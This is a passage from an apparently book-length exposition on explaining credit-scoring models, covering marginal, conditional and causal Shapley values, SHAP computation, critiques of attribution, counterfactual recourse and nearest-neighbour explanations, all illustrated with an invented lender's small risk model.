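In the comparison with all applicants, the section on the law left 12.75 joint points undivided between the missed payment and the debt. The Shapley rule assigns 7.125 of them to the missed payment and 5.625 to the debt. The rule does not determine which comparison group to use, and the choice between the third and fourth rows still determines which reason comes first. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the Shapley method that draws the reference cases only from people whose scores fall within a chosen range. A lender could use it to compare refused applicants with those it only just accepted.

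Which row is useful depends on what the applicant wants to know. The first row helps if she wonders why her risk is higher than a spotless applicant's. The second would help if she knew that her sister had missed a payment and still got a loan. If a refusal letter gives the numbers without the reference, she can't tell which comparison they describe.

### Replacing the inputs that the analyst leaves out

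The last row of the table replaces the missing facts with those of applicants drawn from the whole population. The missed payment gets 17.5 points when the comparison applicant has neither a missed payment nor high debt (65% of the population), 25 when the applicant has only high debt (15%), and 0 when the applicant has also missed a payment (20%). The weighted average is 15.125 points. This is the marginal version of the Shapley value, which many papers call interventional.

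A fact's rarity affects its attribution in this version. If a missed payment and high debt each added 10 points and had no joint effect, the missed payment would get 8 and the debt 7, because fewer applicants have missed a payment. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), find it natural that a value further from the average contributes more to an unusual prediction.

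Drawing from everyone combines the applicant's missed payment with the debts of people who have never missed one. The conditional version, also called observational, avoids this by drawing only from people who share the facts the analyst has kept. For v({missed payment}), it uses only applicants who have missed a payment. Three quarters of them have high debt, so their average risk is 33.85, compared with 23.5 in the marginal version. The conditional attributions are 16.55 for the missed payment, 9.8 for the debt and 2.4 for job tenure, which also sum to 28.75.

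The gap between the two versions is modest here, but it can be much larger. Suppose a model computes risk as 10M, where M is 1 for the 20% of applicants with a missed payment and 0 for the rest. Each applicant's file also contains an exact copy of M under another name, which the model ignores. The average risk is 2, so the explanation for an applicant with a missed payment must divide 8 points among the inputs. The marginal version gives 8 to M and 0 to the copy, because changing the copy alone never changes the output. The conditional version gives them 4 each, because knowing either value reveals the missed payment and so raises the expected risk from 2 to 10.

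### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which in practice gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version in the first place. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number someone enters into the model. Debt and missed payments may affect each other or share a cause in the real world, but only the entered numbers affect the model's output. To find out what one number does, the analyst should set it without changing the distribution of the others, as the marginal version does. Janzing and colleagues worried that other researchers would try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

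Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version suits a different purpose. They recommended the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world from data.

They illustrated the first purpose with a logistic regression trained on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by one version or the other, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting at the top. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the marginal ranking. This was close to inevitable because, in a linear model, an input's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets that input to the average. The experiment confirms what the marginal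 version measures, but it doesn't show that applicants would be better off with it.

For the second purpose, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model was a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional version identified more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group. But the marginal version did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight among correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional version took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants credit to follow correlations may therefore do better to change the model than to use the conditional version.

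The conditional version can also help an auditor look for indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from American health survey data, using a linear model that did not include body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. Similarly, it could have given Dutch citizenship some credit in the childcare benefit model even if the developers had removed it as an input. That credit would be a reason to investigate, but correlation alone could produce it.

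The marginal version is safer for a refusal letter. A lender using the conditional version on the model that ignores the copy could name the copy as a reason, but American law requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the debate over when to use each version as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

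### Adding assumptions about causes

Neither version accounts for causal relationships between inputs. If high debt leads people to miss payments, some of the credit given to missed payments arguably belongs to the debt. Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry condition and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function so that fixing an input changes its effects but not its causes.

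For the applicant, compared with the whole population, the results depend on which way the cause runs:

| Version | Missed payment | High debt | Short job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 15.1 | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Conditional | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Asymmetric, if debt causes missed payments | 12.5 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Causal, if debt causes missed payments | 11.4 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| Asymmetric, if missed payments cause debt | 20.6 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
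| Causal, if missed payments cause debt | 20.3 | 6.1 | 2.4 |

Causal Shapley values also separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs. If debt causes missed payments, 11.2 of the debt's 15 points are direct, and the other 3.8 arise because the debt makes a missed payment more likely.

This is useful where the causes are well established. Here, causation could plausibly run either way, since debt makes payments harder to meet and penalty charges add to debt. The lender could not determine the direction from loan records alone, and the main reason given in the letter would depend on which one it assumed.

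### How software computes the values

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of sets. With 15 inputs, there are 32,768 sets. If the lender calculates each v(S) by averaging predictions across 100 reference applicants, explaining one refusal takes about 3.3 million predictions. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion sets.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is LIME with particular settings. It gives each altered version of the applicant's file this weight:

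π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the full file and for the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. For the applicant and the reference with no problems, each of the other six combinations has a weight of one third. The coefficients are 17.5, 15.5 and 4, the same as LIME's with equal weights, but the surrogate now matches the model's outputs of 42 for the full file and 5 for the empty one.

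The weights become very uneven as the number of inputs grows. With fifteen inputs, a set that keeps one input weighs 1,716 times as much as a set that keeps seven. Fitting the regression to every set takes time proportional to 2ᵈ + d³ for d inputs, so in practice the software fits it to a sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer model runs than estimating each input's Shapley value separately. Sampling makes the results vary somewhat from run to run, though KernelSHAP was much steadier than LIME in Patel's tests, described in the previous section.

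TreeSHAP is a faster method for decision trees and sums of trees, including boosted trees. It follows the branches of each tree, so its running time depends on the number and size of the trees and does not double with each extra input. Additivity lets it explain each tree separately and add up the results. One of its two variants computes the marginal version by comparing the applicant with reference cases. The other needs no reference cases and uses counts of how many training cases went down each branch. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) classify this second variant as conditional in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

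The branch counts give only a rough estimate of the conditional version. Where a tree tests a fact that the analyst has left out, the algorithm splits the case between the branches in the proportions of all the training cases that reached that test. It doesn't adjust the proportions for facts that the tree tests further down. The two small trees from the section on readable models show how much this can matter. Each one gives the applicant a risk of 39.6:

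| Tree | Calculation | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the missed payment first | Exact conditioning | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| Checks the missed payment first | Branch counts | 22.9 | 3.5 |
| Checks high debt first | Exact conditioning | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Checks high debt first | Branch counts | 8.1 | 18.2 |

The branch counts favour whichever fact the tree tests first. In the second tree, they make high debt the main reason, while exact conditioning still gives the most credit to the missed payment. Errors may partly cancel in a model with hundreds of trees that test the inputs in different orders, but a lender cannot count on them cancelling. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that SHAP's tree software had moved to the marginal version. A lender should still check which variant its software uses and record the setting.

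For models in general, the conditional version takes the most computation, because it requires estimating how every possible set of inputs relates to the rest, which can mean up to 2ᵈ distributions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* warns that matching cases directly in the data works badly when the data are sparse. If nobody else in the records has exactly the applicant's income, the only match is her own file, so keeping her income already gives a value of 42. If each of her other inputs is also unique to her, all the inputs get equal shares, however the model uses them. Analysts therefore have to model the relations between inputs, for example with a normal distribution or a neural network, and the explanation then depends on a second model that may be wrong.

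An amortized estimator does most of the computation in advance. The developer trains a neural network on many cases to output the attributions directly, using the same weighted error as KernelSHAP. Explaining a new case then takes one pass through the network, which is fast enough for systems that must respond within milliseconds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used this approach to compare eight versions of Shapley values in a study with fraud analysts (described in a later section). When they checked the network against KernelSHAP run with many samples, the two agreed on the most important input only about 90% of the time, even for the version the network imitated best. If a lender used such a network to write reason codes, roughly one letter in ten could give the wrong main reason.

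### Kumar and colleagues' objections

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two versions as a catch-22. The marginal version evaluates the model on people who may not exist, which is the weakness described in the previous section. In their example, one of the model's inputs is the product of two others, so changing any one of the three alone usually produces an impossible case. The conditional version averages only over real combinations, so it would give the same attributions for both of the previous section's models, which agree on every real applicant.

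But the conditional version's attributions depend on how many columns the analyst includes. When the applicant's file records the missed payment in a single column, that column gets 16.55 points and the high debt gets 9.8. If the file records the missed payment in three identical columns, each gets 6.2 points and the debt gets 7.8, so debt becomes the largest item on the list. The three columns together also total 18.6 points, more than the single column received. The overlapping counts in public records could easily cause a similar problem. Grouping such columns before computing the attributions would help, though someone has to decide which ones belong together.

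Another objection is to additivity. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls this condition "mathematically convenient", and argue that it suits models that are themselves sums. They consider a model that multiplies its inputs, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is 10 and another is 0.1. This result is defensible because setting any one input to its average would reduce the product to zero. But the equal split doesn't help someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes. A list of attributions also doesn't show that the model multiplies, just as the applicant's 17.5 and 15.5 don't show her joint points.

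They also question using the average as the point of comparison. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Shapley values computed against the population explain why her risk is 42 instead of 13.25. No applicant of the invented lender has a risk of 13.25, and nobody expected hers to be 13.25. Using a specific reference solves this, but someone must then justify the choice.

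Chen and colleagues, writing partly in response, accept that the two versions disagree but deny that this is a critical flaw, because each has a clear meaning when used for the right purpose. They add that the two agree when the inputs are independent, and suggest rebuilding models around independent underlying factors. For the applicant's refusal, their reply is convincing about which version to choose, but it does not address the objections to additivity or to the average, which apply to both versions.

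### Credit for inputs that did not affect the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a more radical objection. They look for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the model's decision whatever the other facts are. These sets are like anchors with a precision of 100%. They count a fact as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant fact can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant fact can have a value of zero.

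One of their small examples has three yes-or-no inputs. If the first is 1, the model outputs the second, and if the first is 0, it outputs the third. When the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the model outputs 0. The first two inputs guarantee that result, so the third is irrelevant. Yet if all eight combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125. The third input gets credit because the calculation also averages over cases where the first input is 0 and the third determines the output.

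*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. One reply is that relevance and attribution measure different things. A Shapley value divides the difference between a prediction and an average among the inputs, and the third input does change the expected output when the first is unknown. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply. Its examples include inputs that are essential to a prediction but have a Shapley value of zero, and others that play no part in any explanation but have the largest value.

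The reply is right about the mathematics. But a person who reads a list of "main reasons" will probably think these are the facts that settled her case, and the objection is strong if the list is read that way. The examples use small logical functions and treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, so they don't show how often the problem would change the top few reasons in a real credit model.

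Part of the problem goes away if the lender explains the decision instead of the score. If a refusal has the value 1 and an acceptance has the value 0, the missed payment and the high debt get one half each in a comparison with the applicant with no problems. Short job tenure gets zero because it never affects whether this lender refuses anyone. When the lender explains the score, short job tenure gets 4 points and could appear as a third reason. Explaining the decision doesn't help in Huang and Marques-Silva's example, where the output is already a yes-or-no decision.

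Marques-Silva and his colleagues later changed the target of their criticism. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the errors to the usual value function, not to Shapley's rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) examines replacements for that function that always give irrelevant inputs a score of zero. One replacement assigns a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the three-input example, the first two inputs then get one half each and the third gets zero. These repaired scores can be much harder to compute. For some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, computing the repaired scores is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the circuits grow.

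Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, warn that SHAP values can also be unstable and uninformative when a model is very complex, even without interactions. Two almost identical applicants may get quite different attributions, and neither can see this from her own list. The later section on testing explanations covers the theorems behind this. Günther and colleagues propose putting several SHAP explanations on one card, with information about their stability and instructions on what the reader may conclude. That would help a doctor or loan officer who has time to read the card, but it would not make an unstable attribution a better reason to refuse someone.

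### Why the largest attribution is not advice

The input with the largest attribution may be one that an applicant cannot change, and changing it alone may alter her risk by a different amount from the one listed. Here the largest attribution is 17.5 points, for a missed payment that she cannot undo. Without the missed payment, her risk would fall by 25 points, enough to get her accepted at the lender's cut-off of 25. The listed figure is smaller because it averages over changes made in different orders.

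With other cut-offs, changing the largest item on the list may not be enough to get the applicant accepted, or may not be necessary. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk of 15 or more, removing the missed payment only lowers her risk to 17, which is still too high. If the cut-off is 40, longer job tenure is enough by itself because it lowers her risk to 38, although it is the smallest item. Her attributions are the same in all three cases because they explain her score, which does not depend on the cut-off.

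An attribution can also suggest a change in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where higher is better and x averages 0 across the population. Someone whose x is 1 gets the best possible score of 2, and x, the only input, has a Shapley value of +2. She might conclude that raising x further would improve her score, but any change from 1 lowers it. To tell people what to change, a lender has to run the model on the changed inputs and compare each result with the cut-off.

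## Finding what would have changed the decision

The small credit model allows only eight different files, so the lender can run it on the seven that differ from the applicant's and see which ones it would have accepted:

| Changed facts | New risk (%) | Decision at a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 17 | accept |
| No high debt | 19 | accept |
| Longer job tenure | 38 | refuse |
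| No missed payment, longer job tenure | 13 | accept |
| No high debt, longer job tenure | 15 | accept |
| No missed payment, no high debt | 9 | accept |
| None of the three problems | 5 | accept |

Six of the seven lead to acceptance, but four of those change more than they need to. A useful counterfactual explanation would name only the missed payment or only the debt. Real models have inputs such as income that can take thousands of values, so the software can't list every possible file and has to search for a near one that would be accepted.

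### The nearest file with another outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the problem its usual form. Their example is a letter telling an applicant that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000, and would have made the loan if she had earned £45,000. By their definition, a counterfactual explanation gives different values for some inputs, keeps all the others constant, and states the score that would have resulted. To find the values, the software solves

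min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's file, x′ is the changed file, f is the model, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between the two files. This reverses training, because the model's weights stay fixed and the data change. The first term pushes the score towards the target and the second keeps the changes small. The software finds the best x′, increases λ, and repeats this until the score is close enough. Such a search can settle on a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

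One study looked for changes to the inputs that would alter the output of a neural network, which predicted women's risk of diabetes from eight inputs. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. This explanation gives her one number to discuss with her doctor, without requiring her to understand the network's hundreds of weights.

The distance function largely determines which changes the software proposes. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. When they added up squared differences in the original units, the search mostly changed the grade averages, because these vary over a much smaller range than exam scores. It gave one student an average of −1.6 and another 8.4. They recommend this distance instead:

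d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance of people's values from their median. Dividing by it puts the inputs on comparable scales. Adding absolute rather than squared differences favours sparse explanations, which change few inputs. With this distance, the search did not change the grade average of any student whose results were printed.

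The search also proposed fractional values for race, so Wachter and colleagues ran it once for each permitted value and kept the nearer result. The counterfactuals for both Black students then changed their race to white, which shows that the model used race. The white students' counterfactuals, from the same model, did not mention race. A counterfactual that leaves out an input is therefore not evidence that the model ignores it.

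The recommended distance does not work for the invented lender. Each problem affects fewer than half of its applicants, so every median and every median absolute deviation is 0, and the formula divides by zero.

### Several answers instead of one

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, measure distance on yes-or-no inputs by the share of them that change. By this measure, removing the missed payment and removing the debt are equally small changes, so a method that returns only one answer has to pick between them arbitrarily.

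Their program, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals at once by minimizing

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

where each cᵢ is a changed file and y is the desired outcome. The loss falls to zero once a file is safely past the cut-off, so the search has no reason to demand a much higher income than the applicant needs. The middle term keeps the files near hers.

The last term rewards variety. K is a matrix with an entry for each pair of counterfactuals, equal to 1/(1 + the distance between them), and its determinant is 0 if two of them are identical. The determinant is 0.44 for the pair "no missed payment" and "no missed payment, longer job tenure", and 0.64 for "no missed payment" and "no high debt". DiCE therefore ranks the second pair higher, and that pair is also nearer to the applicant's file.

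After generating counterfactuals, DiCE makes them sparser by restoring slightly changed numerical inputs to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the outcome stays favourable. The user can also rule out changes to some inputs or set limits for others.

In tests on four data sets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct. When Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time on Lending Club loans, the numerical inputs varied up to eleven times as much as with simpler methods, but the suggestions were further from the person's real file. Some were also useless as advice. According to one, a person would have to get married to earn more than $50,000, probably because married people in the data had higher incomes. According to another, a defendant would have got bail if he had been white. The second suggestion does, however, give a developer good reason to examine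 the model for racial bias.

A longer list may still not show the applicant which changes are necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones, and places nearly all existing programs in one family that produces sufficient reasons. For the applicant, clearing the debt is sufficient but not necessary, since removing the missed payment would also work. The applicant needs to remove at least one of the two, but it can be either.

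### Exact searches for linear models and trees

DiCE follows the slope of the model's output, so it doesn't suit boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps and is flat in between. Even on a smooth model, this kind of search can miss a counterfactual that exists. An exact solver finds the smallest change that works or proves that no counterfactual exists.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, find changes that would reverse a linear model's decision. They use integer programming, which minimizes a cost function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The lender lists the values each input may take, and the solver picks a combination that gets the applicant past the cut-off at the lowest cost. In their tests, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

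The small credit model is not linear because of its joint term, but one extra yes-or-no variable, Z, solves that problem:

5 + 10M + 8D + 4L + 15Z < 25, with Z ≥ M + D − 1

The second constraint forces Z to be 1 when the applicant has both a missed payment and high debt. If the lender adds the condition M = 1, because she did miss a payment, every remaining solution has D = 0. This proves that she cannot be accepted without clearing the debt.

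A decision tree gives the same output to everyone who ends up in the same leaf. The software can therefore go through the leaves that lead to acceptance, find the smallest change that would move the applicant into each, and keep the smallest overall. This is harder with boosted trees because the output depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. A solver can represent every threshold in the trees by a yes-or-no variable and require the applicant's values to be consistent across all the trees. Carrillo and colleagues point out that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard in general, so an exact search may take too long on a large model.

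Other exact methods use satisfiability solvers, which look for values that meet a list of logical conditions. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, adapted one of these for experiments with logistic regression and a decision tree.

### What she can actually change

"No missed payment" and "no high debt" explain the refusal equally well. Only the second is useful as advice, because the applicant cannot undo a payment she missed last year. The first still matters if the missed payment was somebody else's, because she can then contest the decision.

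Ustun and colleagues turn recourse into a search over the inputs she can act on. For a fixed model, the software minimizes cost(a; x) subject to

f(x + a) = accept, with a in A(x)

Here a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains the sets feasible for this person. For example, she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If no a meets the conditions, she has no recourse under the model. The researchers propose sending people a "flipset", a list of the easiest feasible sets of changes, each involving a different combination of inputs.

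One study checked whether models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers gave everyone recourse, meaning changes they could make to get a different decision. Some models, including the one with the lowest test error, left some people with none. The cause was an input recording whether the customer had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with whether the customer had defaulted recently. Other models were almost as accurate and gave everyone recourse, so a lender that checks before deployment can sometimes avoid the problem with little loss of accuracy.

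The guarantee depends on the list of feasible changes. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and number of dependants as changeable, including counts of past late payments. One resulting flipset, for a 28-year-old, includes raising the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. That may describe the model correctly, but lenders should not send it to a customer.

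### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that explanations which point to a few inputs are useful to people only under four assumptions:

- A change in an input corresponds clearly to something the person can do.
- The training data are enough to show how changes in different inputs compare.
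- The decision can be treated separately from the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same, always responds to an input in the same direction, and has only two outcomes.

The small credit model shows the flaw in relying on the training data. One of the cost functions that Ustun and colleagues propose measures a change by how many percentiles it moves the person within the population. Removing the missed payment would move the applicant 20 percentiles, clearing the debt 30, and lengthening her tenure 40. The missed payment ranks as the easiest to change because it is the rarest problem, but it is the one she cannot change. The lender can exclude it by hand, but the percentiles for the other changes still measure how common each problem is, not how hard it is to fix.

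A change that gets her the loan may harm parts of her life that are not inputs to the lender's model. For example, she could clear her debt by stopping her pension contributions, and would then get the loan but might be worse off at seventy. To give her better advice, the lender would need to know more about her finances, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues see a conflict here, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices.

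The lender also has to choose which changes to mention, which gives it power over what the applicant does next. Ustun and colleagues print a hypothetical flipset that includes opening a savings account, and a bank that sends this advice may gain a savings customer. The applicant could ask for every possible change instead, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers would reveal the model, which firms want to keep secret.

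### One action can change several inputs

An instruction such as "increase your income" leaves out how to do it, and the method can affect the decision. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment to zero, and may still be refused. If they wait for a raise in their current job, both inputs improve, so a smaller increase in income may be enough.

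The applicant faces a similar choice. If she takes a better-paid job to clear her debt, her job tenure will still be short and her risk will be 19. If she stays where she is and pays the debt off more slowly, her tenure will no longer be short by the time she applies again, and her risk will be 15.

Karimi and colleagues build such side effects into the search. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has an equation for how each input depends on its causes and on background factors specific to the person. The software then looks for actions, not for changed inputs:

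minimize cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here A is a set of actions and h is the lender's decision. F⁻¹ maps the person's file back to her background factors. F_A then maps those factors to x_A, the file she would have after the actions.

In their example, a bank grants a loan when a person's salary plus five times her bank balance reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000, which makes $200,000. Changing one input alone, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary. The calculation then has three steps:

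1. Her salary accounts for $22,500 of her balance, so the other $2,500 comes from background factors.
2. The action sets her salary to $85,000.
3. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total reaches $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the ordinary counterfactual was a raise of $25,000. Karimi and colleagues calculate that the smaller raise takes her about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to her balance. That estimate depends on their cost function, which divides each change by the range of the input. Many people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise.

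Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail because following it has side effects. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who are advised to move their rice paddy uphill. The higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

They then applied the method to German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. Across 50 people, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues had already proved that the causal advice can never require more effort if the causal model is right, so the experiment could only measure the size of the difference. That difference depends on equations they fitted by linear regression to a causal diagram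 they had assumed.

Lenders rarely know the true equations for how inputs affect one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. A probabilistic method can find actions that are likely to succeed using only a diagram of which inputs affect which. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) concludes that explaining a decision and recommending an action require different levels of causal knowledge.

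Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model. They thought one would be too hard to build and to explain to the public, and unnecessary for helping people find errors in their data. They were right that finding errors does not require one. If the lender recorded somebody else's missed payment, correcting the record does not alter the applicant's debt, so changing one input at a time gives the correct answer. But when a lender advises an applicant on what to change in the future, it should at least consider which other inputs would change too.

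### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

The applicant would look like a real group of people if she cleared her debt. About 2% of the invented lender's applicants have a missed payment and short job tenure but no high debt, so the lender has some evidence about how often they repay. Suppose instead, as in the section on altering inputs, that nobody had ever missed a payment without also having high debt. Past loans could then not distinguish the original formula from a plain scorecard:

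risk = 5 + 25M + 8D + 4L

With the scorecard, the applicant's risk without the debt is 34 instead of 19, so the lender would still refuse her. Whether clearing her debt would get her the loan depends on how the model happened to fill a gap in the data.

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real case that the model correctly gave the same outcome, and the model's decision stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual may lie in an isolated region that the model accepts without supporting evidence. The paper shows that post hoc methods are vulnerable to this problem and concludes that checking against the training data still seems necessary. A lender can do that, but an outside auditor who can only query the model usually cannot.

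Even if a suggested value has real support, the applicant still does not know what happens if she goes past it. Günther and colleagues show a random forest in which working more hours gets a person accepted and working still more gets her refused again. They also describe a 32-year-old told to raise her bank balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She may take two years to save the money, and the advice fails if the model treats 34-year-olds differently. Their proposed explanation cards would state such limits.

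Some newer methods give a range of values that would all lead to acceptance, rather than a single value. This suits applicants better, since hardly anyone ends up with exactly the balance stated in their decision letter.

### Advice that costs some groups more

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still make it much harder for one of them to reverse a refusal. Ustun and colleagues tested this on data about 150,000 borrowers. They trained one model on all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set the cut-offs so that each model approved 10% of people. To be accepted, the typical young adult refused by the first model had to move at least 14 percentiles on some input, compared with at least 66 for the typical young adult refused by the second. The difference between the models was smaller for older people.

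This could easily happen, because young adults often lack the credit history that would get them into a lender's data. A lender that has never lent to young adults can't fix this by adding them to its training data, because it has no outcomes for them.

Leaving a protected characteristic out of the model does not prevent the problem either. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German loan applicants without using gender. Women and men with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk could still differ in how much they would have to change to be approved. A lender can check for such differences by running the search for everyone it refuses and comparing the results by group. It should use data on the people it plans to serve, who may differ from those in the training data.

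### Promises broken by a changed model

All these methods assume that the model and the cut-off will be the same when the person applies again. Suppose the applicant clears her debt, which brings her risk down to 19, but the lender has since lowered its cut-off from 25 to 18. It refuses her again, although she did what the letter suggested. She could also be refused under the old cut-off if the lender had retrained the model. If a missed payment now added 17 points instead of 10, her risk would be 26.

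The invented lender can calculate how many people a change in its cut-off would affect. It refuses 15% of all applicants, all of whom could get accepted at the old cut-off by clearing their debts. At the new cut-off, clearing debts is still enough for those with longer job tenure, whose risk falls to 15, but not for those with short tenure, who make up 6% of all applicants. If every refused applicant clears their debts and nothing else on their files changes, the lender will break its promise to 40% of them.

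Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, so that the recommended changes take the person well past the cut-off. They propose it for cases where other inputs change, but it also protects against a modest change to the cut-off. Here the lender could recommend clearing the debt and also staying in the job, which brings the risk down to 15. But she would have to wait longer before applying, and the extra wait would be unnecessary if the cut-off stays at 25.

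*DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds robustness to DiCE's search. Models trained on the original data performed noticeably worse on DiCE's counterfactuals and better on those from the extended version, although some of the extended version's searches took longer. This is only limited evidence about the applicant's problem, because the models in the test all learned from the same data, whereas a lender that retrains a year later will have new loans and possibly new inputs and a different economy.

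A search cannot predict a deliberate change of policy. But the lender controls both the model and the cut-off, so it can put an expiry date in the letter and promise to judge the applicant by the old rules until then. It would accept a few people who are too risky under the new model, and could estimate that cost in advance. If the lender is unwilling to make the promise, it should explain in the letter that clearing the debt would have changed this decision but may not change the next one.

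## Explaining a decision by similar and influential past cases

A counterfactual compares the applicant with an altered version of her file. The lender can also compare her with past applicants, either because they resemble her or because the model learned its prediction from them.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the past cases most like the present one, with their outcomes. The insurer that told Sarah about Claire was using one. The software finds these cases using a measure of distance, the simplest of which counts the facts that differ between two cases.

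Leave aside past applicants with exactly the applicant's file. Three kinds of file are then equally close to hers, with one fact changed in each. People with a missed payment and high debt have a risk of 38, people with a missed payment and short job tenure 19, and people with high debt and short job tenure 17. The lender refuses the first group and accepts the other two, so the choice of neighbour largely determines whether the refusal looks consistent. (An accepted neighbour can also serve as a counterfactual that really occurred.)

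Measuring distance inside the model can break this tie. The terms of the small credit model give the applicant 10, 8, 4 and 15 points. Someone with the same missed payment and debt but longer tenure differs from her by 4 points on one term. Of the other two neighbours, one loses 8 points and the other loses 10, and both also lose the 15 joint points, so their straight-line distances from her are 17 and about 18. For a neural network, the analyst compares the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each case. For boted trees, the analyst can count how often two cases end up in the same leaf. These distances follow the model more closely, but the applicant may see no resemblance between herself and the person the software selects.

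Both kinds of distance work less well as the number of inputs grows. Carrillo and colleagues warn that similarity is hard to define and that cases become sparse. Suppose each person's file contains 200 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population. Two random people differ on about 100 of them, and even the nearest of 10,000 past borrowers will typically differ from the applicant on more than 70. The problem is less severe in practice because real inputs carry overlapping information, but the nearest past case may still differ from the applicant in many ways.

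A handful of neighbours is also a small sample. If people like the applicant default 42% of the time, about 30% of random sets of five will contain at most one default, and an applicant shown such a set will wonder why the lender refused her. A lender that chooses which neighbour to show can always find one who defaulted. Giving the total, such as 21 defaults among 50 similar borrowers, would be more honest, though it still leaves out similar people the lender refused.

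### Prototypes and criticisms

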